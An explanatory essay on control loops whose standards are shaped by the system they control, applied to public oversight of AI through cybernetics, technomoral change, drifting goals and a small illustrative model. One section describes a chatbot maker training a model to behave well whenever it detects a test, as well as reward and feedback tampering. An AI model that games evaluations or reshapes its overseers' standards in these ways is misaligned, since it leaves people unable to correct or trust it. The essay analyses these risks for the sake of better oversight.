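# Controlled systems that reshape their controllers' reference values

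## Control loops and where their standards come from

A control loop keeps a quantity close to a wanted value, called the reference value or, among engineers, the setpoint. The controller, human or not, measures the quantity, compares it with the reference value and acts to reduce the difference. The controlled system is what the controller tries to keep near the reference value. Thermostats and cruise controls work this way, and so does the human body when it sweats or shivers.

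Engineers usually treat the reference value as an input that someone sets from outside the loop. In some loops, however, the controlled system also changes the reference value. A woman subscribes to a video service because it shows her what she likes, and after a year of its suggestions she likes different things. She may be as satisfied as ever, but the service has partly shaped the taste by which she judges it. A moving reference is a reference value that changes in response to the system it is used to control.

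Moving reference values raise a political problem as well as a technical one. People use laws and purchases to try to hold AI systems and the firms behind them to certain standards. But these systems also answer people's questions, select what they read and draft what they write, and people form their standards partly from this material.

### Once round a thermostat

The old-fashioned wall thermostat is the usual teaching example, and Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) explains how it works. Its sensor is a metal coil that winds and unwinds as the room cools and warms. When the room is cold enough, the coil's movement closes an electrical circuit and the furnace starts. As the air warms, the coil moves back, which opens the circuit and stops the furnace. A lever on the outside changes the temperature at which the circuit closes, for example from 16 °C to 20 °C. The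 position of this lever is the thermostat's reference value, which the device doesn't store as a number.

In symbols, if r is the reference value and y the measured temperature, the error signal is

e = r − y.

With the lever at 20 and the room at 16, e is 4, and the furnace runs until e reaches zero. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action reduces the error that started it. The thermostat uses only the sign of the error, since its furnace is either on or off. A car's cruise control also uses the size of the error, opening the throttle wider the further the car falls below the chosen speed.

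Anything else that changes the quantity is a disturbance. For a heated room, this is mostly the weather. Dubberly Design Office borrows a diagram from the systems thinker Donella Meadows that shows two opposing heat flows. The furnace adds heat in response to the gap between the setting and the room temperature, and heat escapes because of the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. In the accompanying charts, a cold room warms quickly to the setting, while a warm one cools slowly to the outdoor temperature of 10 °C.

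A controller can cancel disturbances it has no information about, provided they create a gap between the measurement and the reference value. A thermostat can therefore regulate a room's temperature without measuring the weather, and a cruise control can regulate a car's speed without measuring hills or wind. However, a controller does not correct for a change that creates no gap, however large the change is.

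Neither the furnace nor the air in the room can move the thermostat's lever. It stays at 20 however warm or cold the house gets, until someone moves it. An anchor is whatever holds a reference value in place independently of the controlled system, and a stiff lever is sufficient as the thermostat's anchor.

### Standards that come from within

The hand belongs to someone who felt cold, and she is also a controller, though nobody set her to 20 degrees. William T. Powers, who applied engineers' control theory to living things from the 1950s, held that organisms differ from devices because they generate their own setpoints instead of having an outsider choose them. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, describes the single loop much as an engineer would, with a sensor, a disturbance and a comparator that subtracts one signal from another. But the reference signal reaches the comparator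 from a higher loop in the same organism.

Powers and two co-authors (1960) arranged such loops in a hierarchy. For example, a driver who wants to reach work by nine sees that she is late and settles on a higher speed. To reach that speed, she settles on a firmer pressure of the foot, and her leg muscles contract until the pressure feels right. Each level sets a perception for the level below to bring about. Powers wrote that the higher-order system "decides (no quotes)" on a goal for the lower one, with the parenthesis showing that he meant the verb literally.

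Nobody can read a reference value off a living creature as one reads a dial, so researchers in this tradition infer it. They push gently on some quantity and watch whether the organism pushes back. If it does, they conclude that the organism controls that quantity, and they take the level at which it holds the quantity as the reference value. Simulations built on this idea do well on simple tasks. In one of them a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that wanders up and down a screen. The model computes each new cursor position from the last:

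C_new = C_old + G · e · dt,

where G is a gain factor, e the error signal and dt the length of one time step. Its track matches the person's to within 4.0 per cent of the range of movement. That is good evidence for the loop. It is much weaker evidence for the hierarchy, and no evidence at all about where the topmost standards come from.

The 1960 account offers little detail on that last point. Powers wrote that the highest reference signals come from noise or from the random action of a further component of the model, the N-system. Still, the hierarchy implies that most of an organism's reference values change constantly because of what happens around it. The clock and the traffic raised the driver's target speed, and this was not a problem because the new speed served her older purpose of arriving by nine. The case would be different if months of slow traffic had led her to stop caring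 when she arrived, because the purpose itself would have changed.

### From heating to government

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the control loop to the state. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alongside Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* (1948) treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) describes government as a loop, as Seibel (2012) recounts in *Berechnendes Regieren*. Receptors take in information about the world, which is filtered and passed to a decision centre. The centre compares it with the system's memories of past events and successes, then issues instructions. The results return to the receptors as new information, so the government can check how its actions turned out.

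Deutsch's diagram needs little alteration to fit a society that governs AI.

| Part of the loop | Wall thermostat | Society governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Coil, circuit and furnace | A public and its institutions: legislatures, regulators, courts, large buyers |
| Controlled system | The room | AI systems and the firms that run them |
| Sensor | The metal coil | Incident reports, evaluations of what models can and will do, the press |
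| Reference value | Position of the lever | Public preferences, legal standards, the level of risk that people tolerate |
| Error signal | Setting minus room temperature | The gap between how AI behaves and what people accept |
| Action | Heat from the furnace | Law, purchasing, refusal to use |
| Disturbance | Cold weather | New capabilities, new uses, falling prices |

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand conversations, and people would tolerate one in ten thousand. Testers find the rate and newspapers report it. Some hospitals cancel their contracts, a legislature sets a legal limit, and the firm retrains the model until the rate comes down. This control loop can break at any point. The testers may never get access, or the legislature may know the rate and do nothing. These are familiar ways for oversight to fail, and none of them changes the standard of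 one in ten thousand.

Regulation also has something like Powers's hierarchy. What the public will tolerate guides the legislature, the statute guides the regulator, and the firm's tests must meet the regulator's threshold. An official can enforce that threshold perfectly and still pass on a shift in public tolerance without noticing.

According to Carradore (2013), in *Cibernetica e ordine sociale*, Deutsch distinguishes between fixed and changing goals in *The Nerves of Government*. A fixed goal, such as reaching a given position in space, requires only simple learning, which negative feedback supplies. In politics, the goal more often changes over time. This requires complex learning, which combines negative feedback with positive feedback, in which the returning signal adds to the original input instead of correcting it. Well before that book, Deutsch (1951) mentioned "goal changing feedbacks"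 in a footnote in *Mechanism, Organism, and Society*.

A changing goal is easy to confuse with a moving target. Wiener worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns during the war, and several of the quantities that Carradore lists from Deutsch's book fit that problem closely. Load is the amount and speed of change in the target's position. Lead is the distance between the target's predicted position and the position from which the latest signals came. However the aircraft moves, the gunner's goal is still to hit it. Feedback changes the goal only when it alters what the gunner is trying to do, for instance when a recognition signal shows that the aircraft is friendly and the crew stops firing.

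Deutsch valued the ability to change goals. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, finds it among the measures of growth that Deutsch proposed for political systems, along with growth in autonomous self-determination. Deutsch described power as the ability to do without learning, and Seibel reports that he suspected too much power makes a state less sensitive to its surroundings. On this view, a government that never revised its standards would be in danger, and a public that held AI in 2026 to the expectations of 1963 would be exercising poor control.

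But goal change and self-determination, which Deutsch lists side by side, do not always occur together. A public that revises its view of a technology after living with it has learned something, but if the technology's makers have revised that view for it, the public has also changed its goal and lost some self-determination. Deutsch's scheme offers little help in telling these cases apart. Seibel could draw only one demand from this kind of political theory, to preserve and extend a system's capacity to learn, and he judged that as a political ethic it misses its object. It leaves open which lessons a society ought to accept, and from whom.

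### Where the analogy is loose

A public has no single reference value for AI. Millions of people hold different standards, many hold none until someone asks, and the law reflects a compromise among the people who helped make it, often years earlier. Political cybernetics, the movement that followed Deutsch's book, ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Its designs were precise on paper, but Seibel finds that most of them failed because society did not agree on where to set goals such as happiness or prosperity, or even on how to define them.

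A public also doesn't make a single comparison. A court compares a firm's conduct with a statute, a parent compares a chatbot with what she wants for her child, and a purchasing office looks at price and accuracy. Their verdicts can conflict, and no comparator adds them up. Elections and markets do combine many judgements into one result, but that result also reflects everything besides AI that voters and buyers care about. Finding the public's reference value therefore requires looking at what people push back against, much as Powers's followers do with an organism. Even that is only a rough guide, since people also put up with things they object to when pushing back is too burdensome.

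The parts also overlap. Firms run many of the evaluations of their own models, so some of the sensors sit inside the controlled system. The people who set the standards are largely the people who use the products. It is as if the thermostat's lever, which sets the target temperature, moved a little whenever the room's temperature changed.

So "the" reference value of a society is shorthand for a range of standards, some written into law but most not. The shorthand is harmless as long as we use the analogy only to claim that people correct what they perceive as falling short of some standard and leave the rest alone. Courts and parents both do this, even when their standards differ.

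The error e = r − y reaches zero whether y rises to r or r falls to y. The hospitals and the legislature stop pressing the chatbot's maker if the rate of dangerous answers falls to one in ten thousand, but they also stop if people come to think of one in a thousand as normal. This causes trouble because the error signal alone does not show which has happened. The political theorist Charles Lindblom described a circular control of this kind, in which those whom citizens should control shape what citizens ask for.

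## What counts as changing a controller's standard

A controlled system changes its controller's standard when it causes the reference value to differ from what it would otherwise have been, and the controller then uses the changed value to control that same system. This definition covers an organisation that lowers its targets to match its own poor results, and a subscriber whose video service has shaped her taste in videos.

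The condition about cause compares the standard people hold now with the natural baseline, which is the standard they would hold now if the system had not influenced them. Suppose people once tolerated one dangerous answer from medical chatbots in every 10,000 conversations, and now tolerate five. If a shortage of doctors would have raised that to two anyway, the chatbots account for three of the extra four.

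Comparing today's standard with last year's is simple but unreliable. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. The comparison would also miss influence that keeps a standard from changing. If people were about to demand a much lower rate of dangerous answers and reassuring chatbots talked them out of it, that would count as changing the standard, even though it stayed the same. Nobody can observe the natural baseline, though, which is the standard people would have held without the system's influence, so any figure for it is an estimate.

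The condition about use excludes influence that never returns to the system it came from. A documentary on a video service may turn a viewer against factory farming, which will change how she judges supermarkets but not how she judges video services. Whether influence returns can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If one firm's chatbot makes people more forgiving of a rival's mistakes, the chatbot has not changed the standard for itself, but the AI industry has changed the standard for the industry. A legislature that regulates the whole industry then has a reference value that shifts under the industry's influence.

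### Other ways to escape correction

If a room is at 16 °C and the thermostat's lever is at 20, someone who wants to stop the furnace could turn the lever down to 16, which changes the thermostat's reference value. Three other methods would also stop the furnace but leave the reference value at 20. The person could hold a warm lamp next to the metal coil, so that the thermostat responds as if the room were at 20; cut off the fuel, which leaves the error in place but prevents the thermostat from correcting it; or let the furnace run until the room reaches 20.

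The maker of the medical chatbot has the same choices. It can train the model to behave well whenever it detects a test, which misleads the sensor. It can lobby against the law or tie hospitals into long contracts, which blocks the action. It can make the chatbot safer. Or its product can lead people to accept the chatbot's current rate of dangerous answers.

An accurate record of the chatbot's behaviour helps to tell these cases apart. People who were misled about its behaviour still hold their old standard and will object when they see the record. People who cannot act already object. If people see the true figures and accept a rate they would once have rejected, their standard has changed, although the record does not show why.

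Research on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by giving it numerical rewards, draws a similar line. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates tampering with the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, from tampering with the information that the rule receives. The rule corresponds to the standard and the information to the sensor. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates the problem with a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses it for pushing rocks. The reward at time t is

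R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the grid and Θ_t a parameter that fixes what counts as good. One square in the grid changes Θ_t, so the agent may gain more by visiting it than by fetching diamonds.

The survey also lists feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the users whose judgements train its reward function. Of these problems, this is the closest to AI changing a public's standards. But the designers of the grid can compare the altered parameter with the intended one, Θ_*, while a public has no written record of what it would have wanted.

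### Side effects, incentives and intentions

A spelling checker may lead its users to think a regional spelling is wrong, and they may then prefer checkers that flag it. If its makers built it only to catch typing errors, this change in preference is a side effect that does not help the program meet its objective.

Other objectives create an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour includes changing the evaluator's preferences. Carroll and colleagues look for these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to connect a system's decisions to features of the world and to its reward, the quantity that training raises. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's later state, and that state affects later rewards.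 A recommender that maximises the sum of its rewards over time therefore has an incentive to change the user.

A system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it, perhaps because it has too little data or training, or because it settles on a strategy that works tolerably well without influencing anyone. Conversely, a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human text even if its objective does not reward influence. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues examine the whole training set-up as well as the objective.

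Intention requires more than an incentive. On their account, a system intends an influence if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One definition they review, from Hal Ashton's work on criminal law and algorithms, has four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits. These conditions are hard to check in a language model because researchers cannot directly observe what it foresees.

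People can also intend the influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for the intention in an AI system's designers, the product's purpose or the user. It also offers a test that doesn't require intention, which is whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

None of this measures how large an influence is. A side effect on a billion people can move a society's standards further than a deliberate campaign that reaches a few thousand. The difference between deliberate influence and side effects matters more for remedies, because a better objective can remove an incentive to change people's standards but will leave many side effects in place.

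### Changed beliefs and changed values

A patient may come to accept one dangerous answer in a thousand because she cares less about safety than she did, or because she now believes that tired doctors make mistakes more often than that. Her new standard is the same either way, but if the figure about doctors turns out to be false, she has a reason to return to her old standard only if she relied on that figure.

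New facts have often changed norms in this way. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, recalls that when he was young, hosts commonly offered guests cigarettes, and people considered this polite. Then X-rays showed tumours in smokers' lungs, and researchers used computers to find the statistical link between smoking and cancer. Today, a host who offers a cigarette may shock a guest. Swierstra describes a value as the "why" of a norm and a norm as the "how" of a value. In this example, hosts still value looking after their guests, but better information reversed the norm for how to do it.

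Beliefs that shape a standard differ from readings of the system's behaviour. The chatbot's rate of dangerous answers describes its behaviour, but people decide what to demand of it using other facts, such as how often doctors err and how low any chatbot's rate could go. If a firm lies about its chatbot's rate, it distorts the sensor's reading, whereas if it wrongly convinces people that no chatbot could do better, it changes their reference value, even though they care about safety as much as before.

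Beliefs and values often change together, and the history of organ transplants shows how hard they are to separate. Doctors thought it plainly wrong to take vital organs from a living donor, but a transplant could succeed only if the donor's body had not completely stopped working. Swierstra recounts how a new definition of death, brain death, resolved the conflict by allowing surgeons to take organs from bodies that the older definitions counted as alive.

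The new definition of death reflected both medical knowledge about the brain and a decision about what to permit, and it then governed the transplants that had prompted it. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) treats "dead" and "pregnant" as thick concepts, which describe a condition and also carry moral weight. Redefining such a word therefore changes both what people believe and what they think they may do. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap is also a problem for causal diagrams, which must represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately.

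### Three hard cases

A music teacher persuades her pupils that careful practice matters more than applause. At the end of the year, they praise her lessons on a form that the school uses to decide whether to keep her. This meets both conditions, because she changed the pupils' standard and they applied it to her. If the school judged her by exam results alone, she would have changed the pupils' values but not the standard that controls her job. Calling the first case a moving reference is not a criticism, and she has not manipulated anyone if the pupils know what she is trying to do. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of such an attempt, as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion.

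Medicines are harder to classify. A patient rates her health at four out of ten, takes a new drug for a month and rates it at seven, so her doctor renews the prescription. The drug may have cured her, in which case it met the standard. It may have dulled her awareness of symptoms that are still there, which interferes with the sensor. Or she may feel and do exactly what she did before, but call it a seven because the standard has changed and she now expects less of her body.

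The rating alone cannot show whether the patient's health or her scale has changed. The doctor could measure how far she can walk, and ask her to rate last month's health again. If she now gives last month a seven as well, her scale has probably moved. If the treatment is an antidepressant, even this may not be enough, since mood is part of her health and also affects how she rates the rest of it.

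Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to draft his letters. At first he finds the drafts too cheerful, but after six months he prefers them to his own. He may have noticed that cheerful letters get better replies, or he may have grown fond of the style through repetition. In both cases the assistant has changed his standard if, without it, he would still want sober letters.

But he might otherwise have chosen a rival assistant with the same cheerful style, and his taste would have changed anyway. Simply comparing the two outcomes would imply that the assistant he used had no influence, even though its drafts changed his taste. The better baseline leaves out every assistant of that kind. For a society that governs AI, the baseline would have to leave out the influence of the whole industry, which is much harder to estimate than that of one product.

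### Judging a technology by morals it has changed

Philosophers of technology have studied this loop for years, mostly without the language of control engineering. They usually start from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

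Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. These remedies include keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He also wanted societies to keep looking for errors and to prefer corrigible technologies, whose errors they can put right. By this reasoning, many small units are safer than a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

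These remedies work only if people recognise errors. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek questioned that assumption in *Ethics from Within* (2019), which presents a moral version of the dilemma. People do not know the consequences of a new technology, and by the time they do, the technology may have changed the values they use to judge it. In Collingridge's version, society wants to correct its mistake but finds this expensive. In the moral version, people may no longer see a mistake, so they leave the technology in place even if it would be cheap to remove.

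Kudina and Verbeek propose studying values while a technology is being introduced, when people have begun to react to it but can still change course. They studied Google Glass, goggles with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. They compared the ideas of privacy in people's early comments about the device with the one Google relied on.

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, report that Google understood privacy as control over one's own information and offered this control to the wearer of Google Glass. That did nothing for the people around the wearer, who could not tell whether the camera was recording them. They worried about being recorded on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms, and spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it". They also began to describe privacy in other terms, including the freedom to build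 an identity, the line between remembering and forgetting, and civil inattention, the courtesy with which strangers in public leave one another alone.

The device changed people's standard of privacy, but instead of simply getting used to the camera, they came to expect more of Google than before. A changing reference value therefore does not always move towards what the system already delivers. The evidence shows which meanings people gave to privacy, but not how many people held each one or whether any lasted. Early reactions also cannot show how years of daily use would have affected the objections, and the moral dilemma is mostly about those later years.

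Van de Poel and Kudina use the case to distinguish kinds of value change, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value to fit the situation at hand. If the new interpretation spreads to other situations, the value has adapted. A new value can also emerge when no existing one helps, as they argue sustainability did in the twentieth century. They classify the Glass case mainly as dynamism, or as adaptation to the extent that the new ideas spread into wider debates about privacy.

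Their case of the "right to be forgotten" shows how hard it is to apply the causal condition. Early enthusiasts valued the internet for preserving everything. Then a teacher lost a job over an old Facebook photograph, and people who had served their sentences long ago found that a search for their names still brought up their crimes. In 2014, Europeans gained a right to demand the removal of some such material. The internet seems to have helped produce this standard, which now restrains it. But part of the standard is older than the web, because Britain passed a law in 1974 that lets some offenders leave old convictions behind.

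### Quiet and noisy change

Swierstra calls the general phenomenon technomoral change. He distinguishes a technology's hard impacts from its soft impacts on relationships, hopes and norms. People can measure hard impacts, such as poisoning or explosions, and agree to call them harms. Morality normally consists of routines so familiar that nobody notices them, which Swierstra calls "cold" morality. A new technology can disturb a routine, for instance by letting people break a rule without suffering for it. People then argue about the rule, and cold morality becomes "hot" ethics until a new routine settles.

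Swierstra's main example is the contraceptive pill. It let women ignore the rule of chastity without risking pregnancy, and Dutch sexual morals changed greatly in the following decades. But many people kept their old beliefs, and others had rejected the rule long before. Swierstra therefore pictures morality as a force field in which norms compete and a technology can shift the balance between them. Before the pill, most Dutch family doctors discouraged contraceptives because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies and so to abortions. Because the pill was reliable, the same wish to prevent abortions became a reason to prescribe it.

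Nickel and colleagues object that a routine can change without any argument. They imagine a world in which the pill arrives one year and people simply adjust, as someone does after moving from the country to the city. Conversely, the prospect of a technology can provoke fierce debate while everyone keeps their old routines. The objection matters for control because, although a dispute can be a sign that a standard is changing, someone who looks only for disputes will miss every change that happens without one.

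In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) count morals as changed only when belief and behaviour shift systematically across a wide population. People must also express the shift in moral language and respond to it with moral emotions such as guilt or pride. They distinguish six mechanisms by which technology causes such shifts. Not all of these mechanisms lead back to the technology that started the change.

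| Mechanism | Example | Does the new standard apply to the same technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing options | Ventilators keep a body going after the brain has stopped, which led to a new definition of death | Yes: the definition helps doctors decide when to switch a ventilator off |
| Changing the costs of a choice | Effective contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and the taboo weakened | Yes: people who accept such sex have less reason to object to contraceptives |
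| Enabling new relationships | Communications technology connects people with distant strangers, and they extend moral concern to them | Mostly no: it applies to how people treat strangers |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | Email and mobile phones made a prompt reply seem like a duty | Yes: workers judge their devices by it, and some countries now restrict messages outside working hours |
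| Changing the balance of power | Online prices let car buyers compare dealers and walk away, and salespeople became more honest | No: it applies to dealers |
| Changing perception | Ultrasound images led people to see a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient | Partly: scanning a possible patient looks like ordinary care |

### Learning or erosion

Swierstra thinks that much technomoral change is learning. Disrupted routines are a nuisance, but they make people reflect, and people may end up with better morals than they had before. Television made viewers aware of hungry people far away whom they could otherwise have ignored. He rejects the argument by promoters of technology that people always get used to new things, because it implies that morality can only yield to technology. Van de Poel and Kudina add that old values are sometimes inadequate for new situations. For example,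 even strict control over one's own data would not have protected a stranger in a locker room from someone else's Google Glass.

Others fear that digital technology and AI are slowly eroding people's attachment to privacy, as Danaher and Sætra mention. They also cite Edmund Burke's argument for caution, that an existing order may contain wisdom nobody fully understands. If Burke was right, people could lose a good standard before they understood what it was for. Danaher and Sætra counter with the example of slavery, which some of our ancestors thought was good. If those ancestors had found a way to stop their moral standards from ever changing, they would have made a terrible error permanent.

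People can agree on every causal fact about a change in standards and still disagree about whether the change was good. Suppose cameras have made people care less about being watched. One observer thinks they have shed a needless anxiety, and another thinks they have lost a protection. The people are content now and would have been appalled before, but each verdict relies on one of the standards in dispute. Danaher and Sætra set this question aside by studying what people believe to be right (social morality) rather than what is right (ideal morality). The definition of a changed standard is similarly neutral, because it requires only that the system caused the change and that the controller uses the changed standard. Researchers have proposed formal tests of good and bad influence, but these also require a judgement about which preferences deserve weight.

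Swierstra would leave that judgement to open public discussion. This is sensible advice for organ transplants, because transplant technology did not determine what people read about brain death. It is less reassuring for AI, because AI now produces some of what people read.

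## A control loop whose setpoint follows the system

When a control loop's reference value starts to follow the system, people still measure, compare and correct. But each gap now closes partly because the reference value moves toward the system, so people correct less than they otherwise would, and the system can move a long way while the gap stays small.

### Drift to low performance

In the summer of 1990, American authorities closed ocean beaches because of pollution, or warned swimmers away from them, at least 1,400 times. New York declared 311 closings, while Maryland declared none because it did not close beaches. The next year, people were discussing a national standard for closures. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows (1991) saw this as a sign of decline, because Americans would once have been outraged by any sewage on their beaches and now asked only for a standardised warning.

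Meadows called this pattern drift to low performance, and it is also known as eroding goals or drifting goals. Her primer *Thinking in Systems* describes an actor, such as a hospital or a jogger, that compares its performance with a goal and acts to close the gap, much as a thermostat does. But the goal depends on how well the actor thinks things are going. When performance slips, the goal slips too, which narrows the gap. The actor then does less, and performance slips further.

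Meadows adds that people remember the worst results and dismiss the best as flukes, so they think things are worse than they are. Someone who underrates a hospital lowers her expectations of it, but she also sees a larger gap between its performance and her goal, which is a reason to work harder. A goal that follows performance can drift downward even when everyone judges that performance correctly.

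Her remedy is to "hold goals absolute", however disappointing the results. Better still, people can use their best past performance as the standard, so that the goal raises performance. A record of the best year can serve as a fixed standard because later bad years do not change it.

The beaches are a debatable example. Counting beach closings can't show whether New York's water is cleaner than Maryland's, so a shared definition of pollution might simply improve the measurement. The standard has eroded only if people accept the warnings in place of clean water.

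The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives a clearer case, written for teaching. A food company cuts costs by speeding up its production lines and changing how it cooks and stores a potato snack. Five years later, sales begin to slip, and managers blame a change in eating habits. After two more years they ask customers, who say the snack has got worse. Its quality had first fallen below the company's standard more than ten years earlier, but the standard had drifted down with it. Customers' tastes had not changed, and the lost sales eventually exposed the problem.

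According to the same article, lowering a goal is sometimes wise, for instance when the original goal was misguided. The article describes the key challenge as distinguishing such adjustments from erosion.

### Targets that follow results

Meadows worked in system dynamics, a method of simulating organisations and economies as networks of feedback loops. Its simplest loop has a fixed goal:

improvement = (goal − state) / T,

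where T sets how quickly people act on the gap. Jay Forrester, who founded the field, also wrote about traditional performance. People learn from their own record what to expect of themselves, and this expectation can come to matter more than the goal that management announces.

Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulate an organisation whose staff work towards an implicit goal, a weighted average of the announced goal and their past performance. If the staff give the announced goal no weight, the implicit goal sinks to roughly what they already achieve, and the improvement programme fails. If they give it half the weight, the implicit goal sinks at first, then recovers, and performance eventually reaches the announced goal.

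Barlas and Yasarcan considered this recovery too easy, so they added a deadline of 200 days and a shorter period over which staff judge their progress. Staff who doubt that they can reach the goal lose motivation and give the goal less weight. With these additions, an announced goal of 400 succeeds. With a goal of 450, performance improves for a time, but then the staff give up. With a goal of 600, performance barely improves.

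These results complicate the advice to hold goals absolute, because a standard that people think is out of reach may stop influencing them. In another simulation, the managers start with a goal of 900, lower it until performance improves and then raise it again. Performance reaches about 500 in 200 days. Their goal moves with performance but stays ahead of it, because they insist on a minimum rate of improvement. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and were not measured in real organisations.

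The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March had already described moving targets in 1963. They called an organisation's target its aspiration level and proposed that

A_t = w₁A_(t−1) + w₂P_(t−1) + w₃C_(t−1).

Here A_t is this year's target, A_(t−1) is last year's target, P_(t−1) is last year's performance and C_(t−1) is the performance of comparable organisations. The three weights sum to one. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, links this school of thought to Forrester's through bounded rationality, the idea that people can gather and process only limited information. Last year's result is easy to obtain and helps people set the next target.

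None of the three terms is an independent anchor. Last year's target is an earlier version of the same standard, so giving it more weight slows the drift without stopping it. Comparison with others helps only while they maintain their standards. If every hospital in a region lets its waiting times grow, each can still match its neighbours.

Companies' published targets fit this pattern fairly well. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied the sales targets that 388 American public companies used to set executives' bonuses between 2006 and 2016. In setting each new target, the previous year's sales had a weight of 0.844 and the previous year's target only 0.051, while the industry's median sales had no clear effect. The split between the weights for past sales and past targets is uncertain because the two were very closely correlated.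 In less stable industries, companies gave recent results more weight and old targets less. If public standards behave the same way, standards for a fast-changing technology such as AI would be likely to drift, though a sales target is very different from a public's tolerance of harm.

Companies also set targets for the harm they cause. Berchicci and Tarakci (2022) studied American manufacturers' targets for toxic chemical waste and found that the weight firms gave to past targets, past results and other firms' results changed with how volatile their environment was.

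Some evidence suggests that service standards have eroded across whole industries. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, which models service quality using interviews, observations and company records, starts from the fall in American customers' satisfaction with services, which dropped five percentage points between 1994 and 2000, to 69.4 per cent. If customers' expectations had fallen as fast as the service, satisfaction would have stayed level, so the drop suggests that they did not fall as fast.

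### A small model of a moving reference

A simple model can show how far a moving standard lets a harm rise. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real industry. Let x be the level of a harm, such as the number of dangerous answers that medical chatbots give in every 10,000 conversations, and let r be the level that people tolerate. The harm changes at the rate

dx/dt = d − k(x − r).

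The constant d is a steady upward push, for instance from new and riskier uses. People push back in proportion to the gap x − r, and k is the strength of their response. The gap has the opposite sign from the thermostat's error because people want the harm to stay low. The tolerated level changes at the rate

dr/dt = a(x − r) + b(r* − r).

The first term, habituation, pulls the tolerated level towards the actual level at a speed set by a. The second term, the anchor, pulls it back with strength b towards r*, the level people would tolerate for reasons the system has not influenced.

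When the loop settles, both rates are zero. The first equation then gives a gap of d/k. Substituting this into the second gives r = r* + (a/b)(d/k), and adding the gap to r gives

x = r* + (d/k)(1 + a/b).

The table uses d = 1 and k = 0.5. The time constant is roughly how long the loop takes to complete three-fifths of its response to a change.

| Standard | a | b | Final level of harm above r* | Final gap x − r | Time constant |
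|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at r* | 0 | not needed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Firm anchor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | about 12 |
| Weak anchor | 0.1 | 0.01 | 22 | 2 | about 120 |
| No anchor | 0.1 | 0 | rises for ever, by about 0.17 per unit of time | about 1.67 | never settles |

If people would independently tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, they end up with three under a fixed standard, five with a firm anchor and 23 with a weak one. Only the ratio of a to b affects these final levels, so people who get used to a harm very slowly can still end up far from r* if the anchor works even more slowly.

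With no anchor, the gap settles at d/(k + a), about 1.67. Habituation then raises the tolerated level by a tenth of that gap per unit of time, and the harm rises at the same rate.

### A normal gap and a rising harm

The gap ends at 2 whether the harm settles 2 or 22 above r*, and it is below 2 when the harm rises without limit, so someone who watched only the gap would rate the worst case as the best.

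The gap can shrink while the harm grows. Suppose a society has held its standard fixed, with the harm steady at 2 above r*, and people then begin to get used to the harm, with only a weak anchor. After 10 units of time, the harm has risen to 3.3 above r*, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.7. After 100 units, the harm is 13.2 above r*, but the gap is only about 1.9. Complaints and satisfaction scores largely measure this gap, so a steady number of complaints about chatbots can occur whether the rate of dangerous answers is steady or rising.

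Early figures for the harm itself do not show how strong the anchor is. With no anchor, the harm would be 3.4 above r* after 10 units, almost the same as with a weak anchor. The two paths separate clearly only later, and after 100 units the unanchored harm is 18.4 above r*.

### Late control and lost control

Any anchor, however weak, preserves a form of control. r* appears on its own in the formula for the final level, so the harm eventually moves one for one with it. If new evidence means people would independently accept five fewer dangerous answers, the final number falls by five, whether the standard is fixed, firmly anchored or weakly anchored.

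But the response may come very late. If the unit of time is a month, three-fifths of the fall takes about two months with a fixed standard, a year with a firm anchor and ten years with a weak one. After ten years, the chatbots that prompted the concern will probably be obsolete. People in that society could truthfully say that their considered views determine the outcome, but for most of those ten years it would mostly reflect views they no longer hold.

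With no anchor, b is zero and r* disappears from the equations. Even if people agree, on reflection, that they should accept at most one dangerous answer in 10,000, their agreement has no effect on the rate they get. The loop still responds to disturbances and to how hard people push back, but not to any standard that the system did not help to set. A similar loop can form when firms retrain predictive models on data that the models have influenced.

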